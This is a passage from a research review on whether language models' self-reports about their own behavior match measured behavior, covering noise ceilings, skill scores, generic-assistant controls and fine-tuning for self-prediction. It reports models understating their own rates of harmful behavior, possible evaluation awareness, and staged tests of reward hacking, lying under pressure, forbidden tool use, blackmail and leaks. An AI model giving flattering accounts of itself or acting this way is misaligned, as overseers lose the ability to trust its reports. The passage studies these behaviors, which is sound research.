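No judge in Contreras's study rated a model from its own developer, which rules out the simplest form of favoritism. Controlling for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the replies raised the correlation between self-reports and judge ratings to 0.67. If the judges and the models instead share a standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like, as he suggests, the errors in the self-reports and the ratings are related, and the attenuation formula doesn't apply.

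He also tested whether a single underlying quality could explain all three sets of scores. If so, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, where 0.59 is the correlation between human and judge ratings. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.18, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so 25 models are too few to reject this explanation.

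### Behavior that changes between sessions

Reliability can also be low because the behavior changes from one session to the next. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on implicit bias, honesty about their confidence, risk-taking in a card game, and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions. They asked each model about its intentions and attitudes towards the specific behavior, using 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and instructions, and correlated the answers with the behavior across those combinations. They ran each test once with the questionnaire in the same conversation as the test and once with it in a separate one.

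| Test | Behavior repeated across sessions | Self-report repeated across sessions | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.98 | 0.52 | −0.59 | −0.66 |
| Honesty | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Card game | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.47 | −0.07 |

If we treat the repeat correlations as reliabilities, the maximum expected correlation for honesty is √(0.45 × 0.81), or 0.60, so the 0.53 measured in separate conversations is close to the maximum. For sycophancy, the maximum would be zero. The 0.47 correlation in the shared conversation came from models acting in line with answers they could still see, which doesn't count as a self-report as defined here.

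These ceilings are rough, because the repeat correlations compare a session in which the model could see the questionnaire with one in which it couldn't. For sycophancy, the correlations average −0.02, but one Qwen model's is −0.96. Random noise would give values near zero, so the questionnaire probably changed that model's behavior systematically. Its sycophancy in separate conversations might be quite repeatable, in which case a self-report that failed to predict it would be wrong.

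The result for implicit bias is clearer. The test had models sort words in a way that can reveal stereotypes. Models tended to give more stereotyped answers in settings where they reported a stronger intention to sort without bias, and the behavior was almost perfectly repeatable. The correlation between reported intention and unbiased sorting was a stable −0.66, which noise can't explain because it can weaken a positive correlation but can't turn it into a stable negative one.

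### When always saying no scores 95%

A correlation needs several conditions to compare. Researchers can also score each self-report separately, as right or wrong, but then a model can score well without knowing anything about itself. Zeng and colleagues, who built a benchmark that scores self-reports this way, give the example of a model whose answers flip under edits to the prompt in only 5% of cases. The model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no flip", but the same strategy would score 50% if its answers flipped half the time.

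They therefore subtract a baseline. The skill score is

$$\text{skill} = \text{score} - \text{score of the best dummy predictor}$$

A dummy predictor uses the model's overall pattern of behavior and ignores the individual question. For yes-or-no questions it always gives the more common answer, and for probabilities it always gives the average of the measured values. The model that always predicts "no flip" gets a skill of 0.95 − 0.95, or zero. A model with 5 flips in 100 cases that predicts all 5, but also wrongly predicts 5 others, also gets zero, even though its predictions contain information. Perfect predictions would give it a skill of only 0.05.

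The benchmark has nine tasks. Besides predicting whether an edit will change its answer, the model predicts which of three edits is most likely to change it, how likely it is to answer a question correctly, and how often a feature such as a loop will appear in its code. The questions come from four existing sets on mathematics, programming, harmful requests and social stereotypes, and each of the five runs uses 25 examples from each set. Among 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147.

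Zeng and colleagues compare this figure with a maximum of 1, but most of the tasks can't reach 1. Probabilities are scored as one minus the squared error, and for values between 0 and 1, always guessing the average never scores below 0.75. That leaves room for a skill of at most 0.25. The other formats have different limits:

| Answer format | Number of tasks | Lowest possible baseline | Highest possible skill |
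|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One of three options | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Probability | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Free text | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Averaged over the nine tasks, the highest possible skill is roughly 0.54. To reach it, a model would have to predict its own full replies word for word and have the most varied behavior possible on every task. The best model's 0.147 is still weak, but less so when compared with 0.54 than with 1.

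The labels are noisy too. In one example, the researchers added a note with a slightly wrong weight to a simple arithmetic problem. The note changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10 and Claude Opus 4.7's in 3. All three models had predicted that their answer would stay the same. The benchmark marks Opus 4.7 as correct because most of its answers didn't change, but 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%, and the prediction would be wrong if the true rate were above 50%.

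The main comparison of the 18 models used only one reply per prompt, at temperature 0 where possible. The Anthropic and OpenAI models must run at temperature 1 when reasoning is on, so each of their labels is a single random draw. Zeng and colleagues varied the temperature, the number of replies and the number of examples for Llama-3.1-8B, and the average skill stayed within its original interval each time. These checks support the average for that model but are weaker evidence for models that had to run at temperature 1.

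### The report of 0.92

The code exercise described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reported 0.92 and the measured rate was one in five, shows what noise does to a single score. The score was

$$1-(0.92-0.20)^2 \approx 0.48$$

The exact interval given earlier for one in five tends to be too wide. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from roughly 4% to 62%. The error would be 30 points and the score 0.91 if the true rate were 62%, but 88 points and 0.23 if it were 4%. The measured score of 0.48 is therefore very weak evidence of how wrong the model was.

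Noise lowers the score of a perfect report too. If the true rate is 20% and the model reports 20%, five replies give an expected score of 0.97, and a single reply gives 0.84, because the measured rate can then only be 0 or 1. The baseline falls by the same amount, so on average noise cancels out of the skill score. With $\sigma_t^2$ for the variance of the true rates across questions, the expected skill of a perfect report is

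$$\text{skill}_{\text{perfect}} \approx \sigma_t^2$$

If the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their variance is 1/12, or 0.083. If they are spread evenly from 40% to 60%, it is 0.003, and no practical benchmark could distinguish the perfect report from the dummy predictor.

### Reading a weak correlation

A weak correlation between self-reports and behavior can mean that the reports are bad, that the measured behavior is too noisy, or that the behavior varies too little for anything to predict it. Researchers can often tell these apart by checking the reliability and spread of the measured rates.

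If the reliability is high and the correlation is still near zero, the self-reports are probably inaccurate, though the researcher still has to make sure that the question and the test concern the same behavior. Among Contreras's five traits, guardedness comes closest to this case. Dividing its interval by the ceiling gives −0.63 to 0.21, which is consistent with a weak positive relation with the human ratings but not a strong one.

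Low reliability can come from large errors or from small differences in the true rates, and the remedy is different for each. In the pushback test, a standard error of 4.6 points gave a ceiling of 0.87 when the true rates had a standard deviation of 8 points. If that standard deviation is only 2 points, the same test has a reliability of 0.16 and a ceiling of 0.40. Raising the ceiling back to 0.87 would take about 800 questions per subject instead of 50. A researcher might reasonably decide that differences of 2 points aren't worth measuring.

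When behavior varies little across subjects, the average error can still show whether a self-report is accurate. Suppose a model gives way in about 12% of cases in every subject. If it reports 40% for all of them, the correlation is useless, but the report is still about 28 points too high. A report of 12% for every subject would be accurate, though the model might have reached it by describing AI assistants in general, which only a separate control question can reveal.

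The number of conditions also limits the result. Contreras's intervals for single traits extend roughly 0.35 to 0.45 on either side of the estimate because he had only 25 models, and more ratings per model would narrow them only a little. A study of one model across 50 subjects has a somewhat narrower margin, about 0.28 around a correlation near zero. A researcher needs nearly 200 conditions to have an 80% chance of showing that a correlation of 0.2 differs from zero.

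## Does an accurate self-report describe this model or AI assistants in general?

A model's self-report could be accurate without using any information specific to that model. Suppose most chat assistants abandon correct answers more often in law than in mathematics, and a model has learned this from text about assistants. If asked about its own behavior, it can describe the typical assistant, and the description will fit because the model is fairly typical. To find out whether a self-report contains more than this general pattern, a researcher has to compare it with a prediction from someone who knows about assistants in general but not this one.

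### Observers who guess as well as the subjects

Researchers have long relied on what people say about their own minds. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) points out that linguists use speakers' judgments of which sentences sound acceptable as evidence of the rules they follow. But Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling more than we can know*, argued that people who explain their own behavior are often guessing. In one of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent. The word pairs doubled the share of intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. People who had only read about the experiment guessed which pairs would influence which answers, and their guesses resembled the students'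 explanations. Both the guesses and the explanations were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in the same article shows why accuracy alone proves little. Women read the file of an applicant for a counseling job, in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers saw only a short summary of each fact and guessed its influence.

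| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were almost exactly right about intelligence, but the observers' guesses correlated with the real effects at 0.98, since anyone can guess that good grades make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

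Each correlation in the table covers only five facts. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller argued that the original claim was unfalsifiable and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the similarity between observers and subjects a confounded test. These objections weaken the conclusion that people lack access, because subjects and observers can reach the same answer in different ways. They don't support a claim of self-knowledge, though, since matching answers give no reason to prefer that explanation.

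Privileged access is a way of knowing about oneself that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without watching their own behavior. It also describes a language model that seemed to have such access because it correctly named its sampling temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested this by giving the prompt and the sentence to other models and asking them for the temperature. The model that had written the sentence was no more accurate than the others. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, models generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting, so they were probably judging the temperature from the text.

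### Nine evaluations and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar applied the observer comparison to native dispositions. They measured how often models showed a behavior in each condition of nine evaluations and asked the models to predict those rates.

| Evaluation | What the rate counts | Conditions in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | Favorable decisions on loans, jobs or parole for one group, compared with a reference group | 33 |
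| Capability | Correct answers to exam questions | 23 |
| Pushback | Correct answers abandoned when a user insists on another option | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 |
| Tool misuse | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | 10 |
| Airline policy | Booking changes that the airline's rules forbid | 7 |
| Airline hand-off | Passing the customer to a human agent | 7 |
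| Lying under pressure | Asserting something the model does not believe | 9 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting a person die in staged scenarios | 24 |

The study's twelve entries cover nine models from six companies. Six of the models are small or mid-sized. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each appear twice, once without step-by-step reasoning and once with a little of it. Blandfort and Pawar split every evaluation into two sets of conditions, except agentic misalignment, which they kept for the final test. They used one set to choose the wording of each question, wrote down thirteen predictions, and then scored the other set once. Nine predictions held, one held in part and three failed.

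Many of the measured rates are noisy. The pushback test uses 20 questions per subject, so a model that answers 15 correctly and abandons 3 of those answers has a rate of 20% with a standard error of about 10 points. The researchers estimated the noise ceiling by simulating the measurement with a parametric bootstrap. For a measured rate of 30% on 20 questions, a computer draws 20 random outcomes, each with a 30% chance of showing the behavior. It does this for every condition to produce a list of simulated rates, then repeats the process to produce a second list. The correlation between the two lists estimates the reliability, and its square root is the ceiling. The researchers averaged over 300 such pairs for each combination of model and evaluation. They excluded 15 of the 108 combinations because the reliability was below 0.5 or the behavior never occurred.

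The ceilings are probably somewhat too high, because the simulation treats the measured rates as true rates even though sampling error has already widened their spread. If true differences and sampling error contribute equally to that spread, the real reliability is 0.50, but two simulated lists of the same size would correlate at about 0.67.

### Asking about itself or about assistants in general

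In the basic question, the researchers describe a situation and ask the model in how many of 100 such cases it would act in a certain way. In the generic-subject control, they ask the same question about capable AI agents in general. Each question also has a version that includes the exact test items. The table shows how well each source of predictions matched the measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations.

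| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured rates | Typical share of the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0% |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 16% |
| Model shown its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 23% |
| Separate analyst model shown the same rates | 0.28 | 34% |
| Model shown the exact items and asked about itself | 0.24 | 27% |
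| Model shown the exact items and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 36% |
| Other models shown the exact items, each asked about itself | 0.35 | 47% |
| Measured behavior of the other models | 0.53 | 69% |

Self-reports based only on a description were almost useless, even though they were stable when the researchers repeated the question. Showing the model the exact items helped, but it helped as much when the question was about AI agents in general. The model scored 0.24 when asked about itself and 0.28 when asked about agents in general. The interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.03, so any advantage from asking the model about itself is probably tiny.

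The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against model-specific self-reports than it looks, because it comes from averaging several models' answers. Averaging cancels some of their individual errors, so the average could beat a single model's answer even if all the models were equally good at predicting. A fairer comparison scores one model's answers against every model's behavior. Those answers correlated with the answering model's own rates at 0.27 and with the other models' rates at 0.25.

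The cross-model mean, in the last row, is the other models' average measured behavior in each condition. It predicts best, but it can't be computed for a situation until someone has tested the other models in it. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much of the behavior is shared across models, and don't expect self-reports to beat it.

Models also predicted no better from their own records than from other models' records. The analyst in the table was Claude Sonnet 4, which may be better at reading such records. To separate reading skill from self-knowledge, the researchers gave each of the six smaller models its own record and those of the other five. The predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.24 for a model's own record and 0.25 for another model's.

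### Is the generic question a fair control?

The two questions in the original pair differ in their subject and in the kind of answer they invite, which is a frequency for the one about 100 agents and a statement of principle for the one phrased as "would you." The description also addressed the model as "you" in both versions, so a model could have answered the question about agents in general by imagining its own reply.

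The researchers therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person, so that the two versions differed only in the subject of the final question. When the model saw only a description, its answers about itself correlated with its behavior at 0.07, and its answers about assistants in general at 0.06. When it saw the exact items, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.38. The question about assistants in general had done better with descriptions alone because of its wording, and the question about the model itself did not do better in any version.

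The two sets of answers were equally accurate but not the same. Across conditions, the original item-based sets correlated with each other at only 0.43. The answers to the self question might therefore contain some knowledge of the individual model that their errors hide. To check, the researchers correlated the difference between a model's two answers in each condition with how far the model's behavior departed from that of the other models. The correlation was close to zero in all four versions, between −0.03 and 0.05.

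On the capability test, models that saw the exam questions predicted their own scores better (0.41) than other models' scores (0.21). This advantage may not reflect self-knowledge, because their predictions for another model fitted their own scores (0.28) better than that model's scores. Reading a question seems to trigger some of the same processing as answering it, whichever model the prediction is about. This gives the model a kind of inside information that it can use without knowing anything about its general tendencies.

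### How much there is to know

If all models behave alike, a model with perfect self-knowledge can't do better than an outsider who knows the average. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to one model as

$$\text{specific share} = 1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the others, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. If the correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling 0.9, the specific share is 1 − 0.44, or 0.56.

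The model-specific share is about 0.04 for capability, because models find the same exam subjects hard, and about 0.97 for airline policy, where the average of the other models barely predicts which rules a given model breaks. A null result on capability is therefore only weak evidence against self-knowledge. On airline policy, a model that knew its own habits could have been much more accurate than the generic answer.

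However, the airline test is also the hardest one for self-reports. Each of its correlations is calculated from seven conditions, and even with the items shown, the model sees only the start of a long conversation with a customer. It may fail because it can't foresee the rest of the conversation, even if it knows itself well. The formula also tends to overstate the specific share, because an inflated ceiling and noise in the other models' average both raise it.

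Demographic bias is probably the best test of the nine because the model makes a single decision, the full item is visible, and the specific share is about 0.76. Self-reports from a description correlated with behavior at −0.11. With the items shown, the correlation was 0.26, but the generic question also reached 0.26. The result covers only seven of the twelve entries because the measured bias of the other five was too noisy.

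### The flattering shift

The model's answers do change when the question is about itself. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, it predicted rates 15 points lower for itself than for agents in general (interval 11 to 19). Showing it the exact items reduced the gap to 9 points. On capability, where a high rate is good, its self-reports from a description were 7 points higher than its predictions for agents in general. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it describes the data rather than confirming a prediction.

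The more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. On reward hacking, the models' reports about themselves were 2 points too low on average, while their answers about agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all evaluations, asking about agents in general reduced the average understatement from 19 to 7 points, but individual predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 27 points instead of 25.

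Much of the shift comes from answers of exactly 0%. In the wording experiment, these made up 72% of self-reports based on a description of the behavior, but 49% when the question asked about an assistant in general instead of "you". Models seem to treat "would you" as a request to state a policy. They also denied the behavior more strongly when it sounded worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75% from a vague description, but 0% once the question explained that the behavior meant picking wrong answers for points.

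Survey researchers use list experiments for sensitive questions. Respondents see a list of behaviors and say only how many apply, and the researcher compares the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on the six smaller models, and the resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behavior. If the models were hiding accurate knowledge to avoid an embarrassing admission, this method should have recovered some of it, unless they also understated the totals.

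The shift may be part of a wider pattern. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, report strong self-preference across five studies and about 20,000 queries. However, a model could understate its faults without preferring itself, for example because it was trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Watching new scenarios

A developer who distrusts self-reports could watch the model in scenarios similar to those they care about. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write 25 scenarios for each condition from its description. The model under test went through each scenario twice, and a grader decided whether the behavior occurred. The rates correlated with those from the original evaluation at only 0.14, and at 0.11 when GPT-5.5 had seen the real items. This method takes far more computation than asking the model for a self-report, and asking with the items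 shown did better.

Agentic misalignment was the exception. Misbehavior rates in scenarios written from the description alone had a 0.56 correlation with the real rates, the best result of any method on that evaluation. When GPT-5.5 saw the original prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5.5 copied the prompts' format, such as an email inbox, but rarely recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly every copy of one scenario where real misbehavior rates reached 85%.

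Because the two sets of scenarios gave such different rates, a model's self-report might fit the new scenarios better than the original evaluation. The researchers checked this on the smaller models. On reward hacking, self-reports had a correlation of 0.18 with the original evaluation and −0.02 with the new scenarios. They fit the new scenarios better only on demographic bias, where the correlation was 0.53 with the new scenarios and 0.35 with the original evaluation. A misunderstood description therefore explains some of the errors but probably not the general failure.

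### Do more capable models know themselves better?

The comparison between smaller and frontier models uses only the four evaluations with short exchanges, because several frontier models almost never misbehaved in the longer ones. Frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. When the models saw the exact items, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller ones 0.32. The frontier models' answers matched the smaller models' behavior about as well as they matched the frontier models' own behavior.

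The comparison did not detect a difference, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful improvement. Blandfort and Pawar had hoped to show that any advantage was below 0.05 but could not. Across the twelve entries, more capable models tended to give better self-reports (correlation 0.48), but with so few entries, a trend that size could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.12). A larger set of models could still reveal a real trend.

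### Where the argument could fail

The estimates of shared behavior depend on which models are in the pool. Adding several close relatives of a model would make the average of the other models fit it better and shrink its specific share. Adding unusual models could do the reverse. A share of 0.97 therefore describes how one model differs from the others in this pool.

The researchers excluded nine combinations because the model never showed the behavior, and this floor effect removed some cases in which the models were right. Eight of the nine involved frontier models. In the tool-misuse test, GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool and accurately reported a rate of 0%. But every model in the study gave that answer, including those that did misuse tools, so GPT-5.5's answer would have been the same if its behavior had been worse.

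Evaluation awareness could produce the same zeros, because a tool that a model is obviously not supposed to use looks like part of a test. None of the controls can detect this. The public benchmarks may also have appeared in the models' training data. If so, prediction should have been easier, which strengthens the finding that the models predicted poorly.

The correlations also measure only whether a model knows in which conditions it misbehaves more. A model could know that it gives way more than most assistants without knowing that law is its worst subject. The evidence on overall levels is also discouraging, since on several evaluations the other models' self-reports were too low by almost the same amount as the model's own. Contreras's comparison of 25 models on whole traits likewise found little relation between self-reports and human ratings.

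Blandfort and Pawar call the specific share an upper bound because a model may be unable to report a tendency even if it is stable. They suggest, but did not test, that a model's answer to one prompt is represented in its internal activity while it processes that prompt, whereas its rate across many situations exists only as a pattern in how its parameters respond and isn't represented in any single run. People also have tendencies they can't report. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Poor self-reports are therefore not evidence that a tendency is weak or unstable.

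### Controls for a positive claim

Someone who claims that a self-report reveals knowledge of the particular model has to rule out several other explanations for its accuracy.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result that favors self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the measured rates, and their difference from other models' rates | The behavior is too noisy or too uniform to show individual knowledge | Reliable rates that differ between models |
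| Same question about AI agents in general | The model knows how assistants usually behave | Answers about itself are more accurate |
| Each model's answers scored against every model's behavior | The answers fit any assistant | The answers fit the answering model best |
| Cross-model mean | Some conditions affect all models alike | The self-report predicts differences that the mean misses |
| Outside model with the same information | Anyone could draw the same conclusion from it | The model predicts itself better than the outsider does |
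| New conditions, scored once | The researcher picked the question that happened to work | The advantage recurs |

Suppose model A gives way to 30% of objections in law and 10% in chemistry, while model B gives way to 10% in law and 30% in chemistry. If each model reports its own rates correctly, but both say the typical assistant gives way equally often in the two subjects, general knowledge of assistants can't explain the reports. With only two subjects this could be luck, so the researcher would need to find the same pattern across many subjects.

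The choice of outside model matters because models predict similar models better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* discusses this objection to studies that train models to predict themselves, such as *Looking Inward* by Binder and colleagues. Other researchers found that a model's advantage at predicting itself was no larger than its similarity to itself would suggest. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* interprets the results to mean that models do model themselves better than other models, because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing. A demanding control would use another version of the same model whose behavior differs in a known way. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a second model trained on the same records predicted the target as well as the target predicted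 itself.

The strongest positive result in Blandfort and Pawar's data passes only some of these controls. After they removed what the cross-model mean predicts, self-predictions made with the exact items still correlated with behavior at 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and pushback. But the generic question did equally well on demographic bias and better on pushback (0.43 versus 0.37), so the extra signal may come from reading the items closely.

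## Can a model be trained to report its native dispositions, and does training change them?

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that self-reports are so generic because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. A researcher can supply that reward by measuring what the model does and fine-tuning it to give answers that match. For a native disposition, though, the target answers are estimates that contain errors. Fine-tuning also changes the network that produces the behavior, so a description can be out of date by the time the model has learned it.

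### Predicting single answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions about how they would respond to a prompt. A question might show the start of a number sequence and ask whether the model's continuation would be odd or even, or show a business decision and ask whether the model would pick the wealth-seeking option. The researchers labeled each question by running the model on the same prompt in a separate context and recording its response. They trained on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested on six others. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, GPT-4o did not beat that strategy on some questions, such as predicting the third word of its reply.

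The researchers then trained a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's answers. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 points better than GPT-4o trained to predict them, a gap that should not appear if the examples alone explained the improvement. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of introspection, although a model may simply be better at predicting models similar to itself.

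Fine-tuning also slightly changed Llama's answers, so the researchers trained GPT-4o on the fine-tuned Llama's answers instead of the original's. In another experiment, they deliberately changed a model's behavior by fine-tuning it on another model's answers in some situations. Its answers shifted in other situations too, and they report that its predictions followed the new answers. This suggests that training the model to predict its own answers had taught it more than a fixed list of facts about its earlier behavior.

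All of these predictions concern one prompt that the model can see. The model could work out its answer without writing it and then report whether the answer is odd or even. This does not require knowing how often it behaves a certain way across many prompts. The method also failed when the behavior was a long output, such as a story.

### Training on instilled weights, testing on native ones

Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report something closer to a disposition. They used 50 example choices per character to give GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini random attribute weights for 100 fictitious characters, then estimated the weights the models actually used from 50 new choices per character. They asked for each character's weights ten times, each in a fresh context, and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o (interval 0.47 to 0.62) and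 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini (0.42 to 0.59). Reports from the original models, which had never seen the choices, correlated with the same weights at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the trained models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned each model on correct reports for 50 of the characters, one example per character, and tested it on the other 50. Then they swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75, and the interval for the improvement was 0.16 to 0.29. The highest such correlation they know of in people is about 0.80.

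The third experiment measured native weights. The researchers invented 100 new characters, each facing a new kind of decision, and had the models make 100 choices for each. The models had not been trained on these characters, so their choices reflected existing dispositions, such as which cereal they would pick for Jean Valjean. The researchers estimated the weights from these choices with logistic regression. They asked the models to report the weights before and after training them to report on all 100 original characters.

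| Weights | GPT-4o, before and after training to report | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| Native | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

The interval for the gain on native weights is 0.21 to 0.35, so training on reports of instilled preferences clearly improved reports of native ones. This is the best evidence so far that such training can carry over to dispositions that nobody instilled.

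The third experiment is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because, unlike the first, it had no control for common sense. The native weights describe what the model thinks a character would want, and common sense is a good guide to that. GPT-4o might have described GPT-4o-mini's native weights just as well as its own.

The models may also have learned how to use the answer scale. A model that strongly prefers quiet vacuum systems has a negative weight on noise level, but if asked how heavily it weighted noise, it might answer +80, meaning "a lot". Training examples in which half the weights are negative would correct this and raise the correlation without teaching the model anything about its preferences. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. They also describe the native weights as unchanged by fine-tuning, but give no figures comparing the weights before and after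 the models were trained to report them.

### When the label is a measurement

Plunkett and colleagues could have trained the models to report either the target weights they had tried to instill or the weights estimated from the models' choices. The target weights were exact, but the models had learned them imperfectly, so the estimates were closer to the models' behavior. The researchers used the targets because the models' departures from them probably reflected common sense, such as a preference for larger condos. Training on the estimated weights might have succeeded just by teaching the models to report those departures.

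For a native disposition there is no such choice, since the estimate is the only label available. With $t_i$ for the true rate in subject $i$, the label is

$$\ell_i = t_i + b_i + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the sampling error and $b_i$ is any bias the test adds. The two kinds of error have different effects on training.

Suppose a model gives way to 20% of objections in every subject, and a researcher measures each subject with 20 questions. The standard error is about 9 points, so some labels will be 10% and others 30%. If the model learns only that its reports should be higher in general, these errors largely cancel, leaving an error of about 1.3 points when averaged over 50 subjects. If it instead memorizes a label of 30% for law, its report for law will be 10 points too high.

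Bias in the test that produces the training labels doesn't cancel out. If lettered answer options make the model give way 6 points more often in the test than in conversation, every label is 6 points too high for conversation, and so are the reports the model learns to give. A researcher can catch this error by scoring the reports against a different format, because the format that produced the labels would not reveal it.

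In the third experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on instilled weights with exact labels and used the estimated native weights only for scoring. Errors in those estimates lower the score, which a noise ceiling can allow for, but they don't put false labels into the training data.

### Training on the model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned each model on its own measured behavior, using a quantity that varies widely between models. This quantity, the acquiescence gap, measures how strongly a model leans towards saying yes. In a large set of test questions about behaviors, a "yes" shows the behavior in some questions and a "no" shows it in others. If a model shows a behavior 70% of the time when that means saying yes and 45% of the time when it means saying no, its gap is 25 points. The gaps barely correlate across models, so general knowledge of AI assistants is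 of little use for predicting them.

Each training example showed the model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate. After training, the researchers measured the model's behavior again on 40 held-out categories of questions and compared its predictions with both its old and new behavior.

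| Model | Prediction of own gap before training | Match with new behavior after training | Match with old behavior after training | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models predicted their own behavior better after training, but training also changed that behavior. Gemma's and DeepSeek's changed so little that their predictions matched the old and new behavior equally well. Qwen's predictions fit its old behavior better, so the trained model partly describes how it behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behavior changed most, but in their figures Llama's predictions fit its new behavior much better than its old. Perhaps Llama's behavior moved towards its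 predictions. A model trained to say that it often answers yes might start to answer yes more often, which would make the report accurate by changing the behavior.

The improvement did not generalize far. On the demographic bias test, self-reports became more accurate in all four models. But the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of behavior in three of the four, because fine-tuning had made those three more typical. Blandfort and Pawar correct for this by subtracting the second gain from the first. Gemma's self-reports gained 0.41 in correlation and the cross-model mean gained 0.12, leaving 0.29 that could be specific to Gemma. For the other three models, the remainder was between 0.07 and 0.14. On the pushback test, the correlation between self-reports and behavior rose from 0.06 to 0.29 for DeepSeek but fell from −0.11 to −0.34 for Gemma.

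Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward* with 30,000 examples. Llama's accuracy at predicting its answers to single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates only went from 0.18 to 0.19. In three other model families, accuracy on single prompts rose by 9 to 36 points, and the self-reports again changed little. A model can therefore become much better at predicting its next answer without learning how it tends to behave. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's idea that no single run of the network represents a rate, which would mean that fine-tuning can only teach rates as separate facts. They suggest testing this by looking for a model's rates in its internal activity, but have not yet done so.

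### Chasing a moving target

Blandfort and Pawar call the shift in behavior a fixed-point problem. With $M_0$ for the original model and $b(M)$ for the measured behavior of a model $M$, repeated training would produce the sequence

$$M_{k+1} = \text{finetune}\big(M_0,\; b(M_k)\big)$$

Each round retrains the original model using labels from the latest model. The process has reached a fixed point when $b(M_{k+1}) = b(M_k)$, because the labels used in training then describe the resulting model.

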